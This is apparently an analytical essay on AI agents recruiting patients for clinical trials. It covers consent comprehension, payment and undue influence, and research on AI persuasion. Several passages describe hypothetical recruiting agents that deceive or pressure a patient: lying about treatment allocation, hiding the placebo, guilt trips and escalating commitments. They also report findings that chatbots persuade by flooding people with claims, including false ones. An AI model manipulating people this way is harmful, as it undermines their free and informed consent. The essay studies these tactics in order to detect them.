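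One likely reason is that people can tell when they didn't follow a sentence, but not when they got a fact wrong. If Ana believes that the researchers will choose her pill to suit her, nothing will seem to be missing, and she will sincerely say that she understands. It's also easier to say yes than to admit confusion to someone who is waiting to book an appointment. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska found that doctors, too, commonly overrate how much their patients understand. So the operator learns very little about a person's understanding when a recruiting agent asks "Does that all make sense?" and records a yes.

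Test scores also need careful reading because they depend on the kind of question. Someone who knows nothing has a 50% chance of getting a true-or-false question right, so if 52% of people know the answer and the rest guess, 76% will get it right. Open questions require people to come up with the answer themselves. In the 2015 meta-analysis, studies that used open questions found lower understanding of the purpose of the research, the voluntary nature of taking part and the freedom to withdraw.

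Questions that require reasoning from the facts can be even harder. In the 2025 study *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly whether they had watched a video or read a form, but only about 35% in each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the woman in Appelbaum's interviews who could define "random" but didn't think it applied to her. Participants also preferred the video, although it taught them no more than the form did.

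The timing of a test also affects what it measures. A quiz straight after the explanation partly tests short-term memory, and one held months later partly tests forgetting. In the 2015 meta-analysis, people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found no agreement about when to test. Only 12 of the studies tested people before they consented, while there was still time to correct a mistake. The best time to test depends on when people need the knowledge. Ana needs to know about the nausea when she decides, but she needs to remember throughout the six months that she can leave.

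The tools used to measure understanding are often weak. Faisal and colleagues found just three with good evidence that they measure it reliably. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which researchers use most, wasn't one of them. It is also unclear what score is good enough. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study from 2026, participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a quiz about a consent scenario, but the quiz had no validated cut-off.

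### What AI has done for comprehension

A 2013 meta-analysis of attempts to improve understanding found that better forms and longer discussions helped most, while multimedia didn't produce a significant gain. Longer discussions take up staff time, which is the best argument for having an AI agent do some of the explaining. An agent can answer the same question repeatedly and at any hour. It is harder to establish whether people then understand more, because many studies of these tools measure something else.

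In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) measured comprehension. They built a chatbot called Rumi that went through a consent form section by section and answered questions. The form was for an online survey about problematic social media use. The team randomly assigned people to Rumi or to an ordinary online form with the same content, and analysed results from 238 people. To check whether people had read the text, they added two odd statements, one about a video with an orange cat, and later asked which colours the form had mentioned. Other questions tested whether people could use what they had read, for instance to withdraw from the study.

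Rumi's users did better on both measures. They also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the consent process, compared with 1.24 minutes for people who used the form, so part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Satisfaction with the time and effort didn't differ between the groups, which is rather encouraging given how much longer the chat took. The team didn't treat interest in joining as an outcome.

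Rumi's comprehension results are a poor guide to today's agents, though. Rumi followed a script and drew on a bank of more than 200 questions, with answers the researchers had written or checked by hand, because a model that composed its own answers might get facts wrong. Newer consent assistants, such as the conversational system in *RESPECT* (2026), come from a period when large language models can explain a study in their own words.

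Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to summarise cancer trial consent forms for patients. They surveyed patients at a Boston cancer centre who had just had a real consent discussion for one of the trials. According to Knapen and colleagues, more than 80% said the summaries had improved their understanding and increased their interest.

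Both results are self-reports, and the patients took no comprehension test. An oncologist had also checked and edited every summary before patients saw it, so the survey doesn't measure how well unedited summaries would work. The team used GPT-4 to write 1,335 multiple-choice questions about 91 trials, but tested whether the questions were sound by giving them to paid online readers who had the consent forms to refer to. Giving some of those questions to patients with and without a summary would have shown whether patients learned anything from the summaries.

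A reported rise in interest deserves some suspicion when nobody has tested what people understood. A summary might raise interest because it makes clear what the trial involves, or because it dwells on the new drug and says little about the placebo. An operator who counts only bookings couldn't tell which had happened.

Evidence from patients facing treatment decisions is similarly mixed. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Most assessed AI-written answers or documents, and only five examined AI that helped to obtain a patient's consent. In one comparison, patients who had AI assistance understood a procedure's risks better than patients whose doctor led the discussion. In a study of counselling before vasectomy, providers thought patients understood more when AI was used, which is weak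 evidence if doctors tend to overrate patients' understanding. A study of knee replacement found less anxiety and more satisfaction, but patients might feel calmer either because the risks were explained well or because the explanation made the risks sound smaller.

Much of the other work assesses the text without testing readers. Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, assessed AI-written trial consent forms for readability, understandability and how easily a reader could act on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making and Informed Consent*, a review from October 2026, describes how GPT-4 lowered the reading level of forms from 15 US medical centres from about 14th grade to ninth grade. None of the document studies it covers showed better patient comprehension. In a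 Korean study of liver surgery, AI editing shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. Patients may not notice this kind of loss, because a lay reader has no way of knowing what the original said. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a 2025 review, notes that medical specialists were generally more critical of ChatGPT's simplified forms than lay readers were.

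AI-written text can improve tested comprehension, at least outside recruitment. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), 341 adults recruited online read a hospital discharge letter and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The median score was 4 for a letter written by GPT-4 and 2 for a conventional one; among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is less rigorous than proper randomisation but unlikely to explain a gap that size. However, discharge letters aren't meant to recruit people, and a recruiting agent with a booking target might explain a trial just as clearly but select different facts to explain.

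### Understanding an offer and being free to refuse it

An operator can use a comprehension test to catch some manipulation, the kind that leaves people with false beliefs. If Ana can explain in her own words that chance decides which pill she gets and that half the participants get a placebo, the agent hasn't hidden either fact from her.

But a quiz can catch only the false beliefs that someone thought to ask about. Suppose the operator leaves a worrying safety report out of both the agent's documents and the quiz. Ana can then get full marks without knowing the report exists. An operator that writes both the explanation and the quiz can also coach people on the answers, and the score will then mostly measure how well they remember the coaching.

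Other kinds of influence may not reduce comprehension. Ana might answer every question correctly and then agree because of the $10,000 offer or the guilt trip about her children. Coercion even depends on comprehension, since a threat works only if she understands it.

People can also know about a right and not feel able to use it. In the 2015 meta-analysis, participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that joining was voluntary and that they could withdraw. The researchers suggested that some patients there might not dare to refuse, for fear of their doctor's disapproval. If so, a patient who says she can't leave may be marked wrong for describing her situation accurately, and another may give the correct answer but feel just as unable to leave.

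A low score doesn't show that someone was pressured. Nobody pressured the people who read the 21-page form, and they still missed a third of the questions. To judge whether Ana was free to say no, someone would have to look at what the agent told her, what it offered her and what she thought would happen if she refused.

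## Payment, pressure and the test for undue influence

Offering $10,000 to Ana, who is behind with the rent, looks like undue influence, but it's hard to say exactly what is wrong with the offer. It gives her another option, and she is no worse off if she turns it down.

Offers of this size are very rare. In *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, Wertheimer (2012) gave figures for 467 studies. The median payment was $155, and only 4.3% of the studies paid more than $1,000. But ethics committees worry about much smaller sums than Ana's, and US rules require them to minimise undue influence but don't define the term.

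### What could be wrong with a good offer

The $10,000 probably doesn't coerce Ana. Grady (2001), in *Money for Research Participation*, points out that payment is an offer, not a threat. Having no good alternative doesn't amount to coercion either. Wertheimer gives the example of a patient who agrees to chemotherapy because the cancer will otherwise kill them, though nobody has coerced them. Many committee members use the word more loosely. In a survey that Wertheimer reported, 64.8% said it was coercion if payment got people to take part who otherwise wouldn't, a standard by which most employers coerce their staff.

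Undue influence is more disputed. Wertheimer, Grady and the bioethicist Emily Largent concluded that payment undermines consent only when it distorts how people see the risks and benefits. Wertheimer calls one such distortion tunnel vision, in which people focus on the gain and ignore the drawbacks. On this account, the agent wrongs Ana if the thought of $10,000 keeps her from considering the nausea. If she considers it and decides six months of nausea would be worth the money, she has made an ordinary decision.

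According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel uses a stricter test, under which a very attractive offer is an undue inducement only if it undermines someone's judgement and leads them to accept serious risks to their fundamental interests. But an ethics committee should already have rejected any trial with such risks. If the committee has done its job, an approved trial can't unduly induce anybody by this test, however much it pays.

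This works less well for people whose risks differ from the average. Ruth Macklin, another bioethicist, worried that money tempts people to hide facts that would exclude them from a trial. If Ana takes a medicine that reacts badly with the new pill and doesn't mention it, the committee's judgment of the risks doesn't apply to her. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) accept that some participants hide such facts for money, but they cite research suggesting that larger payments don't make concealment more common. They would rather check eligibility objectively than cap the payment.

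Al and colleagues' own objection to large payments doesn't depend on risk. Suppose someone distrusts the researchers and wants nothing to do with them, but can't turn down the money. Even if the trial is safe and the person understands it perfectly, they are taking part against their will. Al and colleagues' test is whether the person would feel alienated from the decision when looking back on how they reached it. They suggest regret and dropout rates as rough measures, and a provisional limit of €100 for incentives, though they admit that little data supports it. Dropout would be a poor measure if the operator also used an agent to talk participants out of leaving.

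Grady had considered irresistible offers 25 years earlier and was less troubled by them. She granted that a destitute person might be unable to refuse, but questioned whether a ban on payment would help, because that person would then either take part for nothing or lose a chance to earn. She preferred to pay people roughly what unskilled work pays locally and to ask them why they were joining. She would still have forbidden large sums meant only to entice. *Compensation for cures* objects even to that limit, because committee members may be no better than well-informed participants at judging how much is too much.

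In *Paying Research Participants*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017) argue that committees have been asking the wrong question. In 2016, a French drug trial put six men in hospital and left one of them brain-dead. Each had received €1,900 for two weeks in a test facility, and news reports implied that the payment was a sign of something wrong with the trial. Largent and Fernandez Lynch ask whether the sum was unacceptable given what was known when the company offered it. They see no good reason to worry more about pay for research than about pay for other risky activities, and suspect that participants often get too little.

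Al and colleagues reply that underpaying people is a problem of *compensation*, which is payment for time and burdens, and that nobody is owed an *incentive*, which is money added purely to get them to join. The distinction makes sense in principle, but Ana hears a single figure and can't tell how much of it is compensation and how much is incentive. They also argue that research differs from work because it needs no skill and because it intervenes in people's bodies. The first reason seems weak, since many jobs need very little skill. The second is better, and it explains why a reluctant participant is more worrying than a reluctant office worker.

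The demand that Ana agree before the call ends is easier to condemn than the size of the payment, because it gives her no time to think and the trial would be just as good if she agreed on Thursday.

### Paying patients to join two real trials

Whether money distorts people's judgement is partly an empirical question, and Scott Halpern and colleagues tested it in two randomised trials published in 2021. They attached payment experiments to real studies, one of ways to stop smoking for people with depression and one of a walking programme for hospital patients. Chance decided how much money each eligible patient was offered for joining. Physician's Weekly reports these enrolment rates:

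| Study | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 654 people | 22% | 36% ($200) | 47% ($500) |
| Walking, 642 people | 45% | 48% ($100) | 43% ($300) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking study but made no clear difference in the walking study. The researchers thought that patients already saw the walking programme as beneficial and nearly free of risk, so money changed few decisions about enrolling.

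A rise in enrolment doesn't show whether the payment was undue. The trials' protocol, *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)* (Halpern and Stephens-Shields, 2019), describes undue inducement as blunting people's perception of the risks, and unjust inducement as enrolling the poor preferentially. To test for undue inducement, the researchers used patients' ratings of the study's risk on a 10-point scale. Normally, people who think a study is risky are less likely to join. If money dulls their response to risk, these ratings should have less effect on enrolment when payment is offered. The test for unjust inducement similarly checks whether payment changes the relationship between income and enrolment.

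The logic fits into one formula:

log-odds of enrolling = *a* + *b*(influence) − *c*(risk) + *d*(influence × risk)

The odds of enrolling are the chance of joining divided by the chance of not joining, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance gives log-odds of 0, and a 20% chance gives −1.39. In the simplest case, influence is 1 for people who are offered money and 0 for everyone else, and risk is 1 for a high-risk trial and 0 for a low-risk one. For people who aren't offered money, *a* is the log-odds of enrolling in the low-risk trial, and *c* is how much the higher risk lowers them. The offer of money raises the log-odds of enrolling in the low-risk trial by *b*. For people who are offered money, the higher risk lowers the log-odds by *c* − *d*, so a positive *d* means that money has weakened the response to risk.

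### A worked example, and a problem of scale

Suppose that without payment, 40% of people join a low-risk trial and 20% join a high-risk one. Two hypothetical payments, A and B, both raise enrolment in the low-risk trial to 50%, but A raises enrolment in the high-risk trial to 30% and B raises it to 45%.

| | Low risk | High risk | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 40% | 20% | 20 points | |
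| Payment A | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.13 |
| Payment B | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.78 |

Payment B looks worrying on any scale. Risk used to halve enrolment, and now it hardly matters.

Payment A is harder to judge. It raises enrolment in each trial by ten percentage points, so on that scale the response to risk hasn't changed. In log-odds, *d* is slightly positive, because going from 20% to 30% is a bigger step than going from 40% to 50%. For *d* to be zero, 27.3% of people would have to join the high-risk trial. At 28%, the two scales give opposite results. The gap between the trials widens to 22 points, as if payment had made people more careful, but *d* is still just above zero. Neither scale is the correct one, so researchers should choose before they see the results and be suspicious of a finding that appears on only one of them.

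Halpern and colleagues used odds ratios, calculated by raising *e* to the power *d*. A value of 1 means that payment doesn't change the response to risk. They decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the whole confidence interval lay below 2.0. All four results passed, with upper limits of 1.15 in the smoking study and 0.99 in the walking study for undue inducement, and 1.21 and 1.26 for unjust inducement.

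In an editorial on the trials, *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) question the cut-off of 2.0. If 40% of unpaid people joined when they saw little risk and 25% when they saw a lot, while 40% of paid people joined either way, the odds ratio would be exactly 2.0 and the payment would count as undue. If the 25% were 26%, the payment would pass, even though it would still remove the effect of risk entirely. Halpern and colleagues said their conclusion would have held with cut-offs of 1.6 and 1.8, and upper limits near 1 suggest it could hold with even stricter ones. So the generous cut-off probably didn't decide the result, but it would be a bad one to copy.

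Ngo and colleagues also point out that the formula measures how much weight people give to the risk they perceive. If $500 made everyone think the smoking study was safer, their risk ratings would fall and *d* might stay at zero. Halpern and colleagues checked for this and found that payment had no significant effect on perceived risk, understanding, or the time people spent reading about the risks.

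That is fairly good evidence that a few hundred dollars doesn't cloud people's judgement about a low-risk study. It is much weaker evidence about dangerous ones. Nearly half of the people in the smoking study thought it carried risks, but fewer than 10% in the walking study did, so the walking study could barely test whether payment clouded their judgement of risk. The researchers asked only for looser limits on payment in low-risk trials, so nobody should cite them in defence of a $10,000 payment.

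Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients. They suggest that payment may remove barriers that Black patients face more often.

### Looking for reasons to say yes

The distorted-judgement account assumes that people who look mainly at the benefits will make worse decisions. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) tested this by offering 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, most of them chose between a video about why they might want to eat insects and one about why they might not.

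Higher pay biased the students' choice of information, raising the share who picked the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%. After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then name the lowest price at which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to $30 and now wanted $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, against just under a tenth at $30. A second way of estimating the students' prices showed higher pay increasing the losses as well as the gains. But however heavily Ambuehl weighted the losses, it never made sense to allow the deal at $3 and ban it at $30.

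The explanation is that looking for encouragement can be rational. When the pay is high, a person loses more by wrongly refusing and less by wrongly agreeing, so a sensible person will want to hear the case for agreeing. The insect experiment is an easy case, however, because the students found out within minutes what they had agreed to, while someone in a drug trial might find out after months, or never. The students also chose their own video and could read its title. An agent that dwells on the benefits makes that choice for Ana, without telling her that it could have focused on the reasons to refuse.

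### Pressure without money

Grady thought that anyone worried about payment should worry at least as much about other things people need. A very ill patient may have run out of treatments, an uninsured one may get care only through the study, and a trusted doctor may describe the study as the best hope. She cites a survey in which 31% of patients said they'd had no choice but to take part because they had so few medical alternatives. In the same survey, more than 98% said that the decision had been theirs and that they hadn't felt pressured. Both can be true because someone can choose freely from a bad set of options. An operator who asked only about pressure and whose decision it was would miss the patients who felt they had no alternative.

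Al and colleagues note that whether people join a trial depends heavily on whether a doctor raises it and what the doctor recommends. Often the recommendation is just good advice from someone who knows the patient. The doctor's influence becomes a problem when patients take a request to join as medical advice, or think that their care depends on saying yes. Wertheimer describes a patient who joins a study run by their own doctor out of a mistaken fear of losing that doctor's care. Nobody has threatened the patient, so by his definition nobody has coerced them, but the fear affects their decision just as a threat would. Ana might have the same fear if an agent tells her that it is calling "on behalf of your headache clinic". The agent could address this in one sentence by telling her, if it's true, that the clinic will treat her the same whatever she decides.

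Recruiters can also appeal to duty. Wertheimer observes that everyone gains from medical research, but that taking part is sometimes against a person's own interests. Governments solve some such problems by compulsion, as with taxes, but research relies on volunteers. It is honest persuasion to tell Ana that the trial could help later patients. Telling her that they will suffer if she refuses is a guilt trip, and probably false, since the next person on the list can take her place. Coyle and Gillies (2020), in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, describe conditional altruism, in which people want to help others but also want some benefit for themselves. A recruiter who knows this has a reason to add a personal benefit to the appeal, which would encourage the therapeutic misconception.

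*Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) counts money among 93 behaviour-change techniques and argues that using such techniques can be acceptable, even when they exploit biases in how people think. But it calls for researchers to search their own recruitment plans for these influences and disclose them to the ethics committee, and concedes that neither researchers nor committees are well equipped to do this. The law professor Maxwell Mehlman, who helps to lead a $1.6 million project on nudges in consent, is more suspicious. He asks in ACRP's *‘Nudges,’ Complexity, and Private Information Factor into Informed Consent’s Evolution* why recruiters for medical experiments should be free to use methods that advertisers can't, such as subliminal messages.

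The experiments on wording mostly use imaginary trials. Coyle and Gillies found seven experiments, and in one of them 284 people read about a new cholesterol drug. When the form described the benefits as avoiding a loss, 59% agreed to join, compared with 35% when it described them as a gain. The reviewers found much of that wording vague, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other trials.

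In a 2015 experiment, Kim and colleagues told some people that there was "some but very small chance" of benefit and others that benefit was "not guaranteed". Both statements are true, and the second sounds properly cautious, but people who read the second gave a much higher estimate of their chances. The two groups' willingness to join didn't differ significantly, so anyone who looked only at enrolment would have missed the false impression.

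In real recruitment, most strategies achieve very little. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* covers 65 strategies and finds high-certainty evidence on only five. Three of those made little or no difference: sending letters in advance, testing leaflets on readers, and adding multimedia. Phone reminders to people who hadn't answered a letter raised enrolment from about 6% to 12% in two studies. Some of those people had probably just forgotten, and others may have found it harder to refuse a caller than to ignore a letter. Recruiting agents can make such calls cheaply, whatever the reason they work.

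The other strategy that worked was telling people which treatment they were getting. Trials that did this enrolled about ten more people per hundred than blinded trials with a placebo. People evidently care about knowing this, so a recruiter with an enrolment target has a reason to mention the placebo quickly or not at all.

### Testing an agent's instructions

The formula works for any kind of influence, so a tester could replace payment with the agent's instructions. Volunteers would be randomly assigned to an agent with a neutral system prompt or one with the operator's real prompt, including its line about booking a visit before the call ends. Half of each group would hear about a low-risk version of an imaginary trial and half about a high-risk version. If 40% agreed to join the low-risk trial and 20% the high-risk trial after talking to the neutral agent, compared with 50% and 45% after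 talking to the operator's, *d* would be 0.78, as with payment B.

The tester should use the risk stated in the trial's description rather than volunteers' ratings of that risk, which Halpern and colleagues used. Payment doesn't change how the side effects are described to volunteers, but an agent provides that description. If the agent plays down the nausea, volunteers will rate the risk lower, and a test that relies on their ratings could miss the undue influence it is meant to detect.

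A positive *d* wouldn't prove manipulation. In another experiment that Coyle and Gillies review, some people read only that side effects were "common" or "rare", while others also saw percentages. Those who saw only the words estimated that side effects were about three times as likely as the others did, and were less willing to join. An honest agent that supplied the percentages would therefore calm exaggerated fears. If people had overestimated the risk most for the riskier trial, the agent would also make their willingness to join less sensitive to risk.

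A *d* of zero also would not prove that people had chosen freely. Suppose the agent tells every caller that the researchers will pick whichever pill suits them best. This lie multiplies the odds of joining by 2.25 in both trials, so enrolment rises from 40% to 60% in the low-risk trial and from 20% to 36% in the high-risk one. Risk puts people off as much as before on the log-odds scale, so *d* is zero, even though the agent has deceived everyone who joined. A threat to drop people from their clinic could produce the same numbers.

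An average can also hide opposite effects, if the agent lulls some callers and alarms others. And a small test may miss a real change, because measuring *d* takes far more people than measuring whether enrolment went up.

The lie about the pills does show up in *b*, the general rise in enrolment. But a good honest argument for joining would raise *b* too, so we can't tell the two apart from the enrolment figures.

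## How strongly conversational AI moves people to act

A recruiting agent has a positive *b* if more people join a trial after talking to it than would have joined otherwise. No published experiment seems to have measured *b* for an AI agent that tries to persuade people to join a real trial. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's opinions, get them to sign petitions or persuade them to give money away. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led or co-led three of the main experiments.

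Earlier experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But three of those studies tested OpenAI's early GPT-3 models, each writing a single short message. Newer models are much more persuasive in live conversation.

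### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against increasingly skilled human persuaders, starting with members of the public and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, then world championship debaters, and finally 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and could win bonuses.

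Each participant had a text conversation about a UK policy question and rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

In the first two studies, the AI moved people 13.9 points further than the neutral chat did. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then gave some of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The AI's lead over these debaters narrowed to 4.1 points.

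In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that AI outperformed professional work. Chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chats ran to about seven turns, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

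### Real money for Save the Children

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so in their last experiment Hackenburg's team measured what people did with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same cause. The canvassers competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

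People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference is 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The canvassers had to type, with copying and pasting disabled, and they are presumably better at talking. But they had every reason to try hard, and the AI still outperformed them by a wide margin at their own job.

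It's less clear why they lost. Participants rated the AI higher on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy. But someone who has just given away most of a pound may well rate the whole conversation favourably, so these ratings can't identify a cause.

### Thirty-seven claims per conversation

For opinions, a better explanation is that the AI's messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost at once. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

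| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims (statements of fact that someone could look up) per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage over humans.

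The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Counting only the accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%) than counting all of them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. Readers of the 21-page consent form also felt better informed than they were, but a chatbot can evidently produce that feeling with false claims.

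In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many factual claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to argue with information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. An operator who asks an agent to use many facts could therefore get false claims unintentionally.

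The claim-volume explanation warrants caution because it rests largely on a correlation between group averages, and because the restriction on the AI cut length, speed and claims all at once. It also doesn't fit every model. When Chen and colleagues gave chatbots the same instruction to argue with information, GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Even if the number of claims is what makes an agent persuasive, nobody knows why. An agent that makes more claims has a better chance of including the one a person cares about. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. And long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less time to think of objections. Ana makes an informed choice if she agrees to the migraine trial because the agent's thirtieth fact answered her real question, but not if she agrees because she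 couldn't keep up with the messages.

### What was left months later

In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 participants re-rated the policies. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the fading may happen within weeks.

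About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

The fading hardly matters for a one-off donation, because the charity already has the money. It matters more when the agreement commits someone for a long time. Ana could sign up for a six-month trial while she is enthusiastic, then lose that enthusiasm halfway through. She would at least be free to withdraw, unlike someone who has signed a twelve-month contract. We don't know whether people in the follow-up regretted what they agreed to, because nobody asked them.

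### Signing without being convinced

AI may be able to get people to sign something without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants chatted with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step. They told the models to hide their persuasive purpose and debriefed participants afterwards.

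In the first experiment, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, it raised signing by 19.7 points. The second experiment used two newer models and strategies taken from research on getting people to act, and either change could explain the larger effect.

The table shows the eight strategies, with invented examples of how a recruiting agent might use them on Ana.

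| Strategy | What the agent might do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| All of the others, mixed freely | Switch approach as the conversation goes on | 23.7 points |
| Concrete plans | Ask which evening she'll fill in the form, and what she'll do if something comes up | 21.2 |
| Growing commitments | Ask if she cares about other people with migraine, then if she'd help them, then if she'll book | 20.6 |
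| Emotion | Describe a mother lying in a dark room while her children play outside | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Tell her she is clearly someone who acts on her values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Ask how she'll feel next year if she lets this chance go | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| The difference one person makes | Explain what each extra volunteer adds to the trial | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
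| Information about the issue | Give facts about migraine and the need for new treatments | 16.2 |

All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Providing information about the issue was the least effective at getting people to act, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. An operator who chose a strategy by counting signatures would therefore move from facts towards plans and pledges. But the operator could still rely on information, which achieved about two thirds of the largest effect.

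A screening call can build commitment step by step, even if nobody designed it to. Ana agrees to hear more, answers some questions, then hears that she qualifies, and by that point it may feel awkward to say no.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but with so few points to compare, the results don't rule out a relationship. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed so little in their effect on signing that a correlation would be hard to detect.

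Two other findings are more convincing evidence that an agent can obtain a signature without changing what the signer believes. Some strategies had no statistically significant effect on people's support for the petition, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. Signing also rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't.

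This can be harmless. People often mean to do something and never get round to it, and a chatbot that gets a supporter of voting reform to sign a petition for it has arguably helped them. But consent to a trial requires more than sympathy for the cause. Ana may already think migraine research is good, and an agent could take her from that belief to a booked visit without telling her about the placebo or the eight trips to the clinic.

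To find out whether an agent influences people, an operator would have to compare what they do after talking to different agents. If it only surveyed Ana's opinion of migraine research before and after the call, it would find no change and might conclude that the agent hadn't influenced her.

### Personal details and persuasion training

Tailoring arguments to each person, a common fear about AI, has so far added surprisingly little to its persuasiveness. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants, tested several kinds of personalisation. In some conversations the model knew the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in others the researchers had also trained it on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

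Training a model to persuade had a larger effect. The team used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

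This also reduced accuracy, with the share of accurate claims falling by 2.2 percentage points for the open models. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would raise persuasion from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16.0% to 29.7%.

A recruitment firm could do something similar with its own records, since it knows which conversations ended in a booking. This would go further than trying several prompts and keeping the best one, because the software would pick the most effective reply at every turn. The 2025 experiments trained models to change opinions, not behaviour, and the petition results suggest that the gain for behaviour may differ.

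The results on personalisation may also not carry over to medical recruitment. Someone's age and party don't reveal much about which argument on housing policy will move them. A screening call collects information that is far more useful for persuasion, such as what hurts, which treatments have failed and what the person fears.

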